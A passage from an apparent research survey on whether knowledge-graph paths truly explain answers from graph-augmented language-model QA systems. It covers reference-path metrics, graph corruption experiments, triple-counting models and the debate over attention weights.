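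People are sometimes more discerning. Users of *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges penalized mismatches between a text's citations and its reference list. So people's preferences can reflect quality when they notice the difference, but a preference survey can't establish that they noticed it.

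### Judging answers with the graph on screen

The study closest to knowledge paths is *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems* (2025), which observed 14 people using a system named LinkQ. LinkQ uses a language model to turn the user's question into a database query, then runs the query on Wikidata or on a graph of cybersecurity facts. It shows the query as a diagram of entities and relations, along with the steps the model is taking. The answer is the query's result, so the diagram accurately shows what produced it.

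All participants had experience with both knowledge graphs and language models. The researchers warned them that LinkQ made mistakes and showed them an example, but they still often trusted wrong answers and gave the diagrams as a reason. One participant saw the answer that *Gladiator* had won best picture in 2023, remembered that the film was old, and suggested that the sequel might have won. Before running a query, another was certain that the answer would be right because the query's structure looked good.

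This study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the diagrams caused the overtrust. But it shows that users can trust a wrong answer even when the explanation is faithful, because a query can look reasonable and still retrieve the wrong information. Seven of the 14 participants checked an answer by following links to the entries behind it, and five looked up related facts. Four accepted answers without checking.

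One participant wanted to see which facts the model had chosen from, such as all the entries named "Poseidon" when the question was about the film. This resembles the two-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues tested, which gave arguments for and against an answer. People who saw those explanations accepted wrong answers least often in the experiment, although the groups were small. For the fungus question, a system could show the paths from "fungus" to the shower stall, the toenails and the basement next to the path to the cave. Users would then see that all four options have the same kind of support. They might like this display less, since 72.4% of responses rated the two-sided explanations helpful, compared with 83.0% for the one-sided ones.

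## Comparing a system's path with a reference path

Some datasets give the correct path from each question to its answer. A program can then score a system's path by how far it departs from this *reference path*, without human raters. CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA provide at most one fact per question, so these studies use questions about people, places and organizations instead.

### Where reference paths come from

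The easiest method is to pick a path first and write the question from it. Hernandez, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Theseus in the Graph*, did this with Kinship, a toy graph of 24 people in two families, linked by 112 triples. One of its paths is

Penelope → husband → Christopher → son → Arthur → nephew → Colin

and a template turns it into "Who is the nephew of the son of the husband of Penelope?" The question spells out the whole path, in reverse order.

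They also built a much larger dataset, MQuAKE-ST, from Wikidata. It has about 39,000 entities and 724,000 triples. One of its questions is where the institution that educated the founder of the fashion house Miu Miu has its headquarters. The reference path goes from Miu Miu to Miuccia Prada, then to the University of Milan, then to the city of Milan.

Other datasets pair each question with a database query that retrieves the answer. Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, rewrote such queries to return the triples they match. A program then searched those triples for paths from the question's entity to the answer. This method carries over any mistakes in the dataset, and there may be many. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) reports that, in manually checked samples, only 52% of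 the answers from WebQSP and 49% of those from CWQ were correct.

### Two ways to count the differences

*Path edit distance* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the system's sequence of triples into the reference sequence. A distance of 0 is an exact match. Each triple is an edge of the graph, and the other measure, *edge-overlap F1*, ignores the order of the edges:

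precision = shared edges / edges in the system's path

recall = shared edges / edges in the reference path

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a system gets the first two hops of the Penelope question right but then follows "niece" instead of "nephew" and arrives at Colin's sister Charlotte. One substitution would correct the path, so the edit distance is 1. The system's path and the reference path each have three edges and share two of them, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67. The table compares this path with two others that end at Colin.

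| System's path from Penelope | End point | Edit distance | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| husband Christopher, son Arthur, nephew Colin | Colin | 0 | 1.00 |
| husband Christopher, son Arthur, niece Charlotte | Charlotte | 1 | 0.67 |
| husband Christopher, daughter Victoria, son Colin | Colin | 2 | 0.33 |
| son Arthur, nephew Colin | Colin | 2 | 0.40 |

The path with the wrong answer scores better than the other two imperfect paths, even though those reach the right answer. A wrong last hop makes only one triple wrong, whereas an earlier wrong hop usually makes the following triples wrong too, because they start from a different person. The last path in the table is hardly a mistake, since Penelope and her husband have the same son.

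Edit distance also depends on path length. A distance of 1 is half of a two-hop path but a quarter of a four-hop path, so averages from different datasets are not directly comparable. Hernandez and colleagues therefore report two baselines for each dataset. On Kinship, a random walk has an average distance of 2.55 and an F1 of 0.13. A program given the answer but not the question, which takes the shortest path to that answer, always reaches the right person but shares few edges with the reference paths, with an average distance of 2.10 and an F1 of 0.22.

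### When the end point is the answer

In September 2026 the same group applied these measures to eight small language models, with up to about 8 billion parameters each. *The Path Matters* (Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such models can follow a path when that is their only task. At each step, the model receives the question, the path so far and a numbered list of the edges that leave the current entity. It chooses one edge by number and indicates whether to stop. A program makes the move, and the entity where the walk stops is used as the answer, so the model never writes one itself.

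Each prompt included one solved example. These are the results for four of the models on Kinship:

| Model | Right answers | Edit distance | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 | 0.941 | 0.208 | 0.936 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.911 | 0.158 | 0.958 |
| Qwen3 | 0.822 | 0.446 | 0.860 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.436 | 0.832 | 0.783 |

On the Kinship test, Ministral 3 has the best accuracy and Gemma 4 the best paths. Hernandez and colleagues take this as a sign that the most accurate model may not be the one with the best paths. The evidence is thin, because the test has only 101 questions. Ministral 3 answered 95 correctly and Gemma 4 answered 92, and their paths needed 21 and 16 edits in total. On MQuAKE-ST, which has many more questions, Ministral 3 came first on both measures.

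Ministral 3 and MINERVA, an older system trained by reinforcement learning to walk through the graph to the answer, show the difference more clearly. In *Theseus in the Graph*, MINERVA also gets 94.1% of the Kinship answers right, but its average edit distance is 2.17, about ten times that of Ministral 3. Its paths are about as far from the reference as the shortest paths are. Judged only by their answers, the two systems would seem equally good at following the question.

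The opposite problem probably explains some of Llama 3.1's errors. On the MQuAKE-ST questions with a single correct answer, the reference paths average 2.5 hops, but Llama 3.1 took almost four steps per question, where four was the maximum allowed. It seems to have often continued past the answer. A system that follows a two-hop path correctly and then adds a third hop gives the wrong answer but still gets an edit distance of only 1 and an F1 of 0.80.

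### When a model writes the answer

Hernandez and colleagues then used the three strongest models in a search procedure modelled on *Think-on-Graph*, in which the model finally writes an answer in its own words. The *width* is the number of candidate paths the search keeps. The table shows the share of MQuAKE-ST questions for which the highest-ranked path ended at the right entity, and the share for which the written answer was right.

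| Model | End point, one edge at a time | End point, width 1 | Written answer, width 1 | End point, width 3 | Written answer, width 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.728 | 0.289 | 0.412 | 0.152 | 0.307 |
| Ministral 3 | 0.894 | 0.303 | 0.483 | 0.250 | 0.490 |
| Qwen3 | 0.824 | 0.547 | 0.700 | 0.393 | 0.693 |

In every case, the written answer is right more often than the end point of the best path. With Qwen3 at width 3, the written answer is right for 69.3% of the questions and the end point for 39.3%. So for at least 30% of the questions, Qwen3 wrote the right answer although its best path ended somewhere else, and these make up at least 43% of its right answers.

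This can happen in several ways. The model may remember the answer from its training. At width 3, the answer may be on the second or third path. A path may also pass through the answer and continue, or stop one step short and leave the model to supply the last step, as in the question about Australia's majority party.

Other candidate paths can't fully explain why the written answers are better than the paths' end points, because the gap is still 12 to 18 points at width 1, where the search keeps only one path.

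The failure would be almost invisible from answer accuracy alone. When the width went from 1 to 3, the accuracy of Qwen3's written answers barely changed (0.700 to 0.693), while the share of its paths that ended in the right place fell from 0.547 to 0.393 and the edit distance rose from 1.29 to 1.68. The search condition also used different prompts and added several decisions, any of which could have made the paths worse, so this result does not show that searching is harmful in general.

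A system that writes its answer in a separate step can also find the right path and still get the answer at least partly wrong. *Reward on Path* (2026) describes a system that generates paths and passes them to a language model. The generated paths included the reference path for 57.6% of the WebQSP questions that the system did not answer perfectly, and for 51.5% of such questions on CWQ.

### Checking written reasoning against a graph

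Nguyen and colleagues had already found a gap between answers and paths in 2024, in models that received no graph facts. They asked six language models to answer multi-hop questions in numbered steps. For each step, a program looked for the most similar triple in a graph, using the meaning of the sentence and the names in it. If the similarity score was below 0.7, the step counted as a factual error. Each step also had to begin where the previous one ended, and the last had to arrive at the correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues call reasoning that passes all three checks "faithful".

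The test used 1,421 questions from CWQ and 1,813 from GrailQA, another dataset based on Freebase. The scores are F1 values, which here also penalize a model for declining to answer or ignoring the required format.

| Model | CWQ answers | CWQ reasoning | GrailQA answers | GrailQA reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36.5 | 25.2 | 16.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 32.5 | 19.4 | 13.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 40.4 | 27.4 | 18.8 | 2.1 |
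| Vicuna 33B | 44.5 | 15.9 | 18.3 | 1.0 |
| LLaMA2 70B | 49.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 2.9 |
| ChatGPT | 49.9 | 37.1 | 23.7 | 4.2 |

The average gap is about 16 points on both datasets. If every path that passed the check came with a right answer, as the definition requires, ChatGPT's reasoning failed the check for about a quarter of its right answers on CWQ and more than four fifths on GrailQA.

The check can catch a correct answer that the written steps don't support. In one of the failures, a model was asked for the currency of the country that used the Brazilian cruzado. It wrote that the cruzado was once the currency of Brazil, then that Brazil is the country where people used the cruzado, and then gave the correct answer, the Brazilian real. Both steps express the same triple, and neither mentions the real.

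Other failures may be errors by the checking program. To keep the graph small, Nguyen and colleagues included only the triples that the datasets' own queries return, so a true step by another route may have no match. On 100 ChatGPT responses, the program agreed well with two human annotators, with F1 scores of 89 for reasoning that passes and 91 for reasoning that fails. But the annotators had the reference paths and were told to mark a step as wrong if its contents were not in them, so this agreement can't show that the program judges other routes correctly. Triples missing from the graph could account for part of the very low reasoning scores on GrailQA.

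Nguyen and colleagues also conclude that the gap grows with model size. It roughly does on GrailQA, but the reasoning scores there are so close to zero that the gap mostly follows answer accuracy. On CWQ, the smaller Qwen model has a slightly larger gap (13.1 points) than ChatGPT (12.7).

In a second test, they gave the models ready-made paths and asked whether each was valid. ChatGPT was right 90% of the time and LLaMA2 78%, which they take as evidence that the models can recognize valid reasoning. However, only one of the four equally weighted categories contained valid paths, so a model that rejected everything would score 75%. LLaMA2 came close to this, accepting only 19% of the valid paths.

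These models all date from around 2023, but the basic finding has held up. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that checks reasoning step by step against a supplied text, 49.5% of the responses with at least one unsupported step still reached the right answer.

### Classing answers by their source

Another approach is to identify which part of the system produced the answer, which requires no reference path. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, August 2026) introduced a system that makes this fairly easy to record. A language model first picks a chain of relations, and a program follows the chain through the graph to collect candidate answers. If the question sets a further condition, the model builds another chain to test it.

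For example, one question is which team with the fight song "Bow Down to Washington" Nate Robinson played for. The first chain leads from Robinson to eight teams, and the second keeps only the team with that song, Washington Huskies football. If the second chain fails, the language model filters the candidates using its own knowledge. If the first chain fails, the model answers without the graph.

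Each answer belongs to one of three classes. It is *structured* if it comes entirely from running chains on the graph, *synthesis* if the graph supplies partial results and the model decides among them, and *parametric* if it comes from the model alone. The classes have weights w of 1, 0.5 and 0. The *Knowledge Grounded Rate*, or KGR, is the average weight over N questions:

KGR = (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_N) / N

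The other metric multiplies this rate by the F1 of the answers:

Faithful-F1 = KGR × F1

If 60 of 100 answers are structured, 20 are synthesis and 20 are parametric, the KGR is 0.70. With an answer F1 of 0.60, Faithful-F1 is 0.42.

The table gives the results in percent. Every system uses GPT-4.1-mini as its language model. Plan-on-Graph is a search system similar to *Think-on-Graph* that can also revise its plan.

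| System | WebQSP F1 | WebQSP KGR | WebQSP Faithful-F1 | CWQ F1 | CWQ KGR | CWQ Faithful-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, step by step | 46.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| *Think-on-Graph* | 57.5 | 56.5 | 32.5 | 41.2 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 64.0 | 63.3 | 40.5 | 42.2 | 37.1 | 15.7 |
| Chain-of-Relations | 78.0 | 90.4 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 69.1 | 39.9 |

Liu and colleagues' system does best on every measure, and their results with DeepSeek-V3.1 are similar. Removing the chain for extra conditions lowered the KGR on CWQ from 69.1 to 49.8 and the F1 from 57.8 to 52.0.

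The structured class is the most informative because the answer is exactly what the chains return. The combined figures are less informative because different mixes of classes can produce the same score. A KGR of 69.1% could mean that 69.1% of answers were structured and the rest parametric, or that only 38.2% were structured and the rest synthesis. Publishing the share of each class would resolve this ambiguity.

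Faithful-F1 has a more serious flaw: it multiplies two averages. Two systems could each get half their answers right and take half their answers from the graph, but the first system's right answers could all come from the graph while the second's all come from the model's memory. Both would have a Faithful-F1 of 0.25. Multiplying each answer's weight by its own F1 before averaging would give 0.50 for the first system and 0 for the second, which fits the metric's name much better.

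The classes can also be hard to apply to other systems. In *Think-on-Graph*, a language model always writes the final answer, so on a strict reading no answer is structured and the KGR can't exceed 50%. Its KGR on WebQSP is 56.5%, so Liu and colleagues must have classed some answers as structured, though the model may have remembered them.

### What a match proves

A poor match with the reference path may only mean that the system took another legitimate route. When a question has several reference paths, Hernandez and colleagues use the one closest to the system's path, which helps if the dataset lists every legitimate path. A later audit, *How Benchmark Graph Construction Shapes Multi-Hop KG Navigation* (Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues, 2026), shows how much can depend on that list. In PathQuestion, an older dataset built from Freebase, one question asks for the child of Shah Shuja's parent.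 The reference path leads from Shah Shuja, a Mughal prince, to his parent and back to him. In a larger version of the graph, the same two relations also lead to his brothers, including Aurangzeb. Most people would consider "Aurangzeb" the better answer, but it counts as an error.

When the audit accepted every path with the same relations as the reference, Gemma 4's average edit distance on the larger graph fell from 1.90 to 1.24 and its F1 rose from 0.38 to 0.61. About a third of the apparent distance therefore came from the choice of reference paths. The shortcut through Penelope's son would still fail this rule because it uses different relations.

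Some reference paths are poor explanations. In PathQuestion-Large, a companion dataset, 95% of the three-hop reference paths visit some entity more than once. In a third of the dataset's records, the entity in the question is itself a correct answer, so a system could answer correctly without following any path.

A good match shows only that the system produced the path the dataset's creators had in mind, and Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human-written "correct" explanations applies here too. If a language model writes the answer separately, even a perfectly matching path may not have influenced it. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) notes that a model that has memorized an answer may give it without using the facts in its prompt.

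The one-edge-at-a-time test avoids this problem because the end of the walk is the answer, however badly the path matches the reference. A system that reaches Colin through Victoria has an edit distance of 2, but its path records exactly how it got there. Edit distance therefore does not measure faithfulness, although Hernandez and colleagues call it a measure of "path fidelity".

The record doesn't show why the model chose each edge. A model that already associates Miu Miu with Milan might pick edges because they seem to lead there, in which case the answer would have determined the path. Or it might match words in the question to the names of relations.

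*Theseus in the Graph* gives some evidence of how shallow the reasons can be. MINERVA was trained on Kinship questions phrased like "nephew of the son of the husband of Penelope". When the researchers reworded the test questions, for example as "Penelope's husband's son's nephew", its accuracy fell from 94% to 20% and its paths became almost as poor as a random walk, although the graph and the reference paths had not changed. MINERVA had evidently learnt to handle one sentence pattern, and nobody could have discovered this by reading its paths for the original questions.

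## Corrupting the graph to see whether answers change

Researchers found MINERVA's weakness by rewording the questions and leaving the graph unchanged. The opposite experiment keeps the questions and corrupts the graph. If a trained model uses its facts as a person would, turning facts such as "child, at location, classroom" into nonsense should lower its accuracy. If its accuracy doesn't fall, either the facts contributed little to its answers or the model uses them in a way that has little to do with their meaning. In both cases, it is hard to defend presenting one of those facts as the reason for an answer.

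Raman and colleagues ran this experiment alongside their study of human ratings. They trained two fused models with ConceptNet, using BERT-Base as the text encoder. One was MHGRN, and the other was a *relation network* (RN), which adds up path vectors weighted by attention, as Wang and colleagues' model does. Raman and colleagues then froze the models, which kept them from adapting to the damaged graph, altered every triple in ConceptNet, and ran the test questions again.

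### Five kinds of damage

- *Relation swapping* picks two triples at random and exchanges their relations.
- *Relation replacement* picks a triple and gives it whichever relation a scoring model finds least believable between those two entities.
- *Edge rewiring* keeps the first entity and the relation, but replaces the second entity with one that has no link to the first. "Child, at location, classroom" might become "child, at location, glacier".
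- *Edge deletion* removes triples until only ten are left in the whole graph.
- *Learned perturbation* replaces relations too, but a program trained by reinforcement learning chooses the replacements.

The learned version changes one triple at a time. The program draws an entity at random, chooses one of its triples, and picks a new relation from a shortlist of the least believable ones. Its reward rises as the frozen model's answer probabilities get closer to the correct answers, so it learns to choose changes that keep the model accurate even as they make the graph less believable.

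To measure how much meaning survived, Raman and colleagues used an *aggregated triple score* (ATS). A model from Li and colleagues' work on completing ConceptNet gives each of the n triples in the damaged graph a score s between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to belong in the original, and the ATS is the average:

ATS = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n) / n

The undamaged graph has an ATS of only about 0.94 because the scorer is imperfect. The ATS does not measure how much of the graph is left. It is still above 0.92 after edge deletion because the ten surviving triples are genuine.

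Two other scores compare the graphs' structure, the first by how tightly each entity's neighbours link to one another and the second by how many links each entity has. Identical graphs score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as differences add up over all the entities. Every kind of damage scored below 0.2 on the first and below 0.01 on the second, even relation swapping, which changes only the labels and leaves every link in place. The structural scores are therefore a poor guide to how badly the links were damaged.

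Here are the results for RN. The last three rows are controls that tamper with the model's vectors instead of the graph.

| Condition at test time | CommonsenseQA accuracy | ATS | OpenBookQA accuracy | ATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only model | 53.41 | – | 62.00 | – |
| Original graph | 56.87 | 0.940 | 66.80 | 0.934 |
| Relation swapping | 53.42 | 0.831 | 67.00 | 0.857 |
| Relation replacement | 53.42 | 0.329 | 66.80 | 0.269 |
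| Edge rewiring | 53.42 | 0.505 | 66.60 | 0.620 |
| Edge deletion | 52.21 | 0.933 | 66.80 | 0.923 |
| Learned perturbation | 55.21 | 0.322 | 67.30 | 0.255 |
| Graph vector set to zero | 53.10 | – | 64.80 | – |
| Random graph vector | 52.60 | – | 64.75 | – |
| Random entity and relation vectors | 53.02 | – | 64.45 | – |

The two datasets tell different stories, and a summary such as "damaging the graph makes no difference" fits only OpenBookQA.

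### CommonsenseQA

The graph raised RN's accuracy by 3.46 points, or about 43 of the 1,241 test questions. Swapping relations removed the entire gain, even though every entity kept its neighbours and the graph kept the same mix of relations. So RN's answers depend on which relation joins which entities. Swapping also changes the graph less than it seems to, because a swap between two triples with the same relation has no effect. If 60% of triples had the same relation, at least 36% of swaps would change nothing.

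MHGRN behaved similarly, with accuracy falling from 57.21 to 53.42 after swapping. Raman and colleagues also varied the share of triples altered for this model. Relation replacement reduced accuracy to the text-only level at 60%, whereas swapping did so only at 100%.

The controls are consistent with this interpretation. When Raman and colleagues replaced the graph vector with zeros or random numbers, the gain disappeared, as expected if the gain came through that vector.

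A fall in accuracy can overstate how much useful information the model has lost. A frozen model has never seen a damaged graph, so the unfamiliar input may mislead it as well as deprive it of facts. Edge deletion left RN 1.2 points (about 15 questions) below the text-only model, which suggests that the damaged graph did mislead it. Retraining on the damaged graph would show how much the relations help a model that has had the chance to adapt. Testing the frozen model is better for assessing explanations, because that is the model that produced the answers.

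Oddly, the table also gives exactly 53.42 for swapping, replacement and rewiring, though these are quite different operations and each score is supposedly an average over three runs. Raman and colleagues don't comment on this. The general pattern is probably sound, but I would not rely on the second decimal place.

Even when undamaged, the graph added few right answers. The text-only model scored 53.41% and RN scored 56.87%, so the graph's net contribution was about 43 of RN's 706 right answers. Printing a path with every right answer overstates the graph's role, because it implies that the graph mattered each time.

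### OpenBookQA

Here the graph appears to add 4.8 points, or 24 of 500 questions, and almost no corruption removes that gain. The most striking result came from deleting edges until only ten triples were left in all of ConceptNet. Hardly any question can then have had a path between its entities, but accuracy was still 66.80, the same as with the full graph. MHGRN lost 0.4 points, or two questions.

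The facts available at test time therefore don't explain the 4.8-point gap. The most likely explanation is a difference in training. The figure of 62.00 comes from a separate model trained without a graph, and training with a graph encoder attached may have left RN with a better text encoder. Some of the gap may also be due to chance. *GNN is a Counter?* lists results for a text-only RoBERTa model on the same dataset that vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2.37 points. If Raman and colleagues' models varied as much, a gap of two points between averages of three runs would not be unusual.

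The zero-vector control seems at first to contradict this, because it lowered accuracy to 64.80, two points below the result with an almost empty graph. Raman and colleagues conclude from their controls that the damaged graphs still contain useful information beyond noise. That can't be right for a graph of ten triples. A better explanation is that a vector of zeros disrupts the final scorer, which never received one in training, while the almost empty graph probably produces a vector closer to the usual range.

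A more recent experiment shows how large this effect can be. In *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting*, Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied G-Retriever, which gives a large language model the same graph twice, as text and as a vector from a graph encoder. Setting the vector to zero lowered scores by between 60 and 82 points on three datasets, but replacing it with the average vector from the training set lowered them by less than two. The language model therefore depended on receiving a vector of roughly the usual kind, but hardly on receiving the one for the specific question. Anyone repeating Raman and colleagues' experiment should include the average vector as a control.

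Even with vectors of zeros, RN kept 2.8 points of its 4.8-point gain. Those vectors contain no information about fungus or caves, so at least that part of the gain can't come from facts.

None of this proves that paths never changed an answer on OpenBookQA. Accuracy is a total, so changes in opposite directions cancel. If deleting the graph turned 30 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right, accuracy would stay at 66.80 although 60 answers had depended on the graph. Raman and colleagues report only accuracy. Because the model is frozen, they could easily have compared its answers question by question before and after the damage, which would have been much more informative about explanations. Di Francesco and colleagues compared answers in pairs and also measured the probability of the correct answer, which can change even when the answer doesn't.

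The difference between 67.30 and 66.80 is only two or three questions, which is too small to interpret. Di Francesco and colleagues found that re-running identical weights could move a score by a full point. Raman and colleagues suggest that altering relations sometimes corrects errors in ConceptNet, and no doubt it sometimes does, but the higher score here isn't evidence of that.

### Did the learned perturbation hide the signal?

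On CommonsenseQA, relation replacement and learned perturbation lowered the ATS by almost the same amount, to 0.329 and 0.322. Replacement removed the whole gain from the graph, while learned perturbation kept 1.80 points of it, about half. But the program learned to do this by searching for relations that score poorly yet have much the same effect on the frozen model as the originals. The perturbed graph may therefore still contain the useful signal in a form that people can't read.

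In one altered path, for example, "print, antonym, handwritten" became "print, not desires, handwritten", which no longer makes sense to a reader. But if the model's vectors for the two relations happen to have similar effects, the change makes very little difference to the model. The program could even have improved on the original. Because its reward depends on the correct answers, it might have learned to attach relations that the model favours to triples that tend to connect to correct options.

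The objection rightly rules out the conclusion that the models ignore the graph, and the difference between 53.42 and 55.21 is evidence that they respond to it. But the objection doesn't show that the paths work as explanations. If a model gives much the same answers whether the printed relation is "antonym" or "not desires", a reader who takes "antonym" in its usual sense will misunderstand the model. Raman and colleagues similarly conclude that these models don't use graph information in a way that makes sense to humans.

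The OpenBookQA result doesn't depend on this argument at all. Nobody optimized the edge deletion to preserve anything.

### Counting triples instead of following paths

If a model responds to the graph but not to its meaning, it must be using something else. *GNN is a Counter?* offers the best-supported candidate. The study first pruned three fused models (KagNet, MHGRN and QA-GNN) by letting training remove any weights they could do without, and accuracy did not fall. The layers that process the entity vectors were dispensable, so the graph encoder could work without information about which entity was "fungus" and which was "cave". The part that encodes the relation and the type of entity at each end was hard to prune.

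They then built a model that uses only this information. It describes each triple by its relation and by whether each end belongs to the question, the option or neither. It counts how often each combination occurs in an option's graph, and a small network turns the counts into a score. Each option has its own counts because the system, like Lin and colleagues' KagNet, retrieves a separate piece of the graph for each one.

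These are the results on CommonsenseQA with RoBERTa-large as the text encoder, with the spread between runs.

| Graph module | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 68.69 ± 0.56 |
| KagNet | 69.01 ± 0.76 |
| MHGRN | 71.11 ± 0.81 |
| QA-GNN | 73.41 ± 0.92 |
| Counts of single triples | 73.62 ± 0.12 |
| Counts over two hops | 74.13 ± 0.08 |
| Graph Soft Counter | 74.48 ± 0.41 |

The Graph Soft Counter in the last row learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each combination and adds the weights across the graph. It has about 3,000 parameters, compared with 2.8 million in QA-GNN's graph module. Its lead over QA-GNN is about as large as the variation between runs, so the safe conclusion is that counting does as well as the elaborate encoders.

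A model could answer some questions correctly just by counting triples. One question in Raman and colleagues' slides is where a child likely sits at a desk, and the options are a schoolroom, a furniture store, a patio, an office building and a library. Suppose the graph had "at location" triples from both "child" and "desk" to "schoolroom", but only from "desk" to the store, the office building and the library, and none to the patio. A model that adds 0.5 for each triple would give the schoolroom 1.0, the patio 0 and the other three 0.5. It would get the right answer without joining any two triples into an argument. Replacing "child" and "desk" with any other concepts would not change the scores, as long as the links stayed the same.

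Such counts are probably informative because of how people write questions. Someone who wants "schoolroom" to be the only right answer will use several words associated with schoolrooms, and ConceptNet tends to link associated words. If the system then printed "desk, at location, schoolroom", the path would be true and would have added to the score. But the office building has the same kind of triple. The system chose "schoolroom" because it had one more triple, which no single path can show.

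The soft counter performed best when it was given only the entities mentioned in the question and the answer option. Adding up to 256 neighbouring entities, which allows longer paths such as "child" to "classroom" to "schoolroom", slightly lowered accuracy.

The paper calls the soft counter highly interpretable because anyone can print its weights and trace a score, but the weights are strange as reasons for an answer. For links between two question entities, "desires" has a weight of 0.89 and "does not desire" has 0.70. Replacing one with the other would reverse the fact but change its count by only about a fifth, and a learned perturbation could exploit such a substitution. The nine largest weights all belong to links between question entities. These links are largely the same for every option, so they raise all the scores together and hardly help to distinguish the options.

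The weight for "at location" between a question entity and an option isn't among the thirty largest, so it is below 0.04. This makes sense for CommonsenseQA, where the wrong options often have the same relation to the source concept as the right one. Most people would want to see the triple "fungus, at location, cave", but it would have almost no weight in this model.

Raman and colleagues' CommonsenseQA results fit fairly well with the idea that the more complex models also count. RN's accuracy didn't hold up when relations were swapped, as expected if it counts each relation separately rather than counting links and ignoring their labels. Counting can't explain the OpenBookQA results, where accuracy held up with almost nothing left to count. The soft counter gained 5.5 points over text alone on that dataset, and it would be worth deleting its graph to see whether the gain disappears.

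Zhai and Zubiaga (2023) argue in *Towards Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanation Through Deep Alignment in Commonsense Question Answering* that patterns of links can raise accuracy without producing faithful explanations, because the text model makes up for what the graph encoder fails to learn about the entities. This seems right, though the choice of explanation is as much at fault as the model, since a faithful explanation of a model that counts would be a tally for each option.

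### Do other systems pass the test?

Several kinds of system also still perform well when their facts are corrupted. *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* (2023) examined methods that insert triples into a language model's input or its internal vectors. Random or irrelevant triples worked about as well as matching ones, and sometimes better, across 12 datasets.

Raman and colleagues got a slightly different result with recommender systems, which use graphs of facts about films or music to predict what a user will like. On the music dataset Last.FM, a system named KGCN scored 55.99 with the original graph and 50.75 without one, on a scale where guessing gets 50. Its score barely changed when they swapped the relations (55.98) or gave every item random neighbours (55.91), but fell to 50.96 when they deleted the links. The gain from the graph depended on having links, but apparently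 very little on which links they were. In *KG4RecEval*, Zhang and Wang (2024) tested a wider range of recommenders and found that removing or randomly distorting the facts did not necessarily lower accuracy.

Di Francesco and colleagues corrupted the entities, links or relations used to compute G-Retriever's graph vector, and found no effect on accuracy that they could separate from noise. The vectors for different questions were nearly identical even before corruption. A single learned vector not computed from any graph did as well as the real ones on WebQSP (71.25% against 70.33%). Removing the text version of the graph, however, lowered accuracy by 19 to 51 points.

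They also redesigned the system so that the vectors differed between questions. On a dataset about the contents of images, this made the answers depend on the graph vector, and computing it from the wrong graph now lowered accuracy by 5.3 points. But accuracy with the right graph fell from 81.35% to 72.50%. A developer who chose between the two versions by accuracy would pick the one that uses the vector less.

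Results can differ between datasets even when the task requires the graph. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Evidence Is Not Enough*, asked language models how many hops separate two entities, which depends only on the links. Shuffling the graph input hurt performance in some domains and made little difference in others.

Systems can also clearly pass this test. *Actions Speak Louder than Prompts* (2025) compared ways of connecting language models to graphs, including one in which the model writes code to query the graph. The study shuffled the links at random, ten times for each of seven datasets. Accuracy fell significantly for every method that used the links, but stayed the same for a prompt that included no information about an item's neighbours.

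## Removing the text model's own route to the answer

A fused model can stay accurate on a corrupted graph because its text encoder also reads the question, and a fine-tuned text encoder can answer most CommonsenseQA questions without any graph. Aglionby and Teufel use this to argue against graph-based explanations. An explanation drawn from the graph encoder leaves out the text encoder's reasoning, so they call it "necessarily incomplete", whatever the extraction method.

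An incomplete explanation may still be a good one. If the path accounted for nine tenths of the model's preference for "cave" and the text encoder for the rest, most users would be happy with the path. If the shares were reversed, the path would mislead them. Judging the explanation therefore requires measuring these shares, and fixing the problem also requires knowing how the text affects the answer.

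### Where the text gets in

The most obvious route is through the final scorer, which takes the text vector as a direct input in both models that Aglionby and Teufel tested, QA-GNN and MHGRN. This input is equivalent to the text term in Wang and colleagues' linear score, and it can decide the answer whatever the graph contains.

The graph encoder also receives the text vector, because it needs the question as input. In QA-GNN, the vector becomes a node that exchanges messages with the entity nodes. If the text encoder already favours "cave", it could pass that information to the "cave" node through these messages, and the graph encoder would then appear to have found the answer. In MHGRN, the text only sets the weights on paths. Aglionby and Teufel argue that any reasoning in MHGRN's graph encoder can therefore appear in a graph explanation.

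That probably gives MHGRN a little too much credit. The text encoder reads the answer option along with the question, so it could learn to predict from the text whether the option is correct, then put weight on high-scoring paths if it is and low-scoring paths if it isn't. The displayed path would be real, but the text encoder would have selected it to match a prediction it had already made.

Removing both routes would not settle which triples to display. QA-GNN and MHGRN use attention weights to choose them, but a large weight may be a poor guide to what influenced the answer.

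### The dispute over attention

The dispute began with models that read text, where the weights fall on words. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often disagreed with other measures of importance, such as how much the output changes when a word is deleted. They could also often find very different weights that gave almost the same prediction. If two sets of weights highlight different words but lead to the same prediction, it is hard to call either set the reason for it. Serrano and Smith had more mixed results in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019). Larger weights sometimes went with larger effects on the prediction, but rankings that also used gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each weight, often predicted the effects better.

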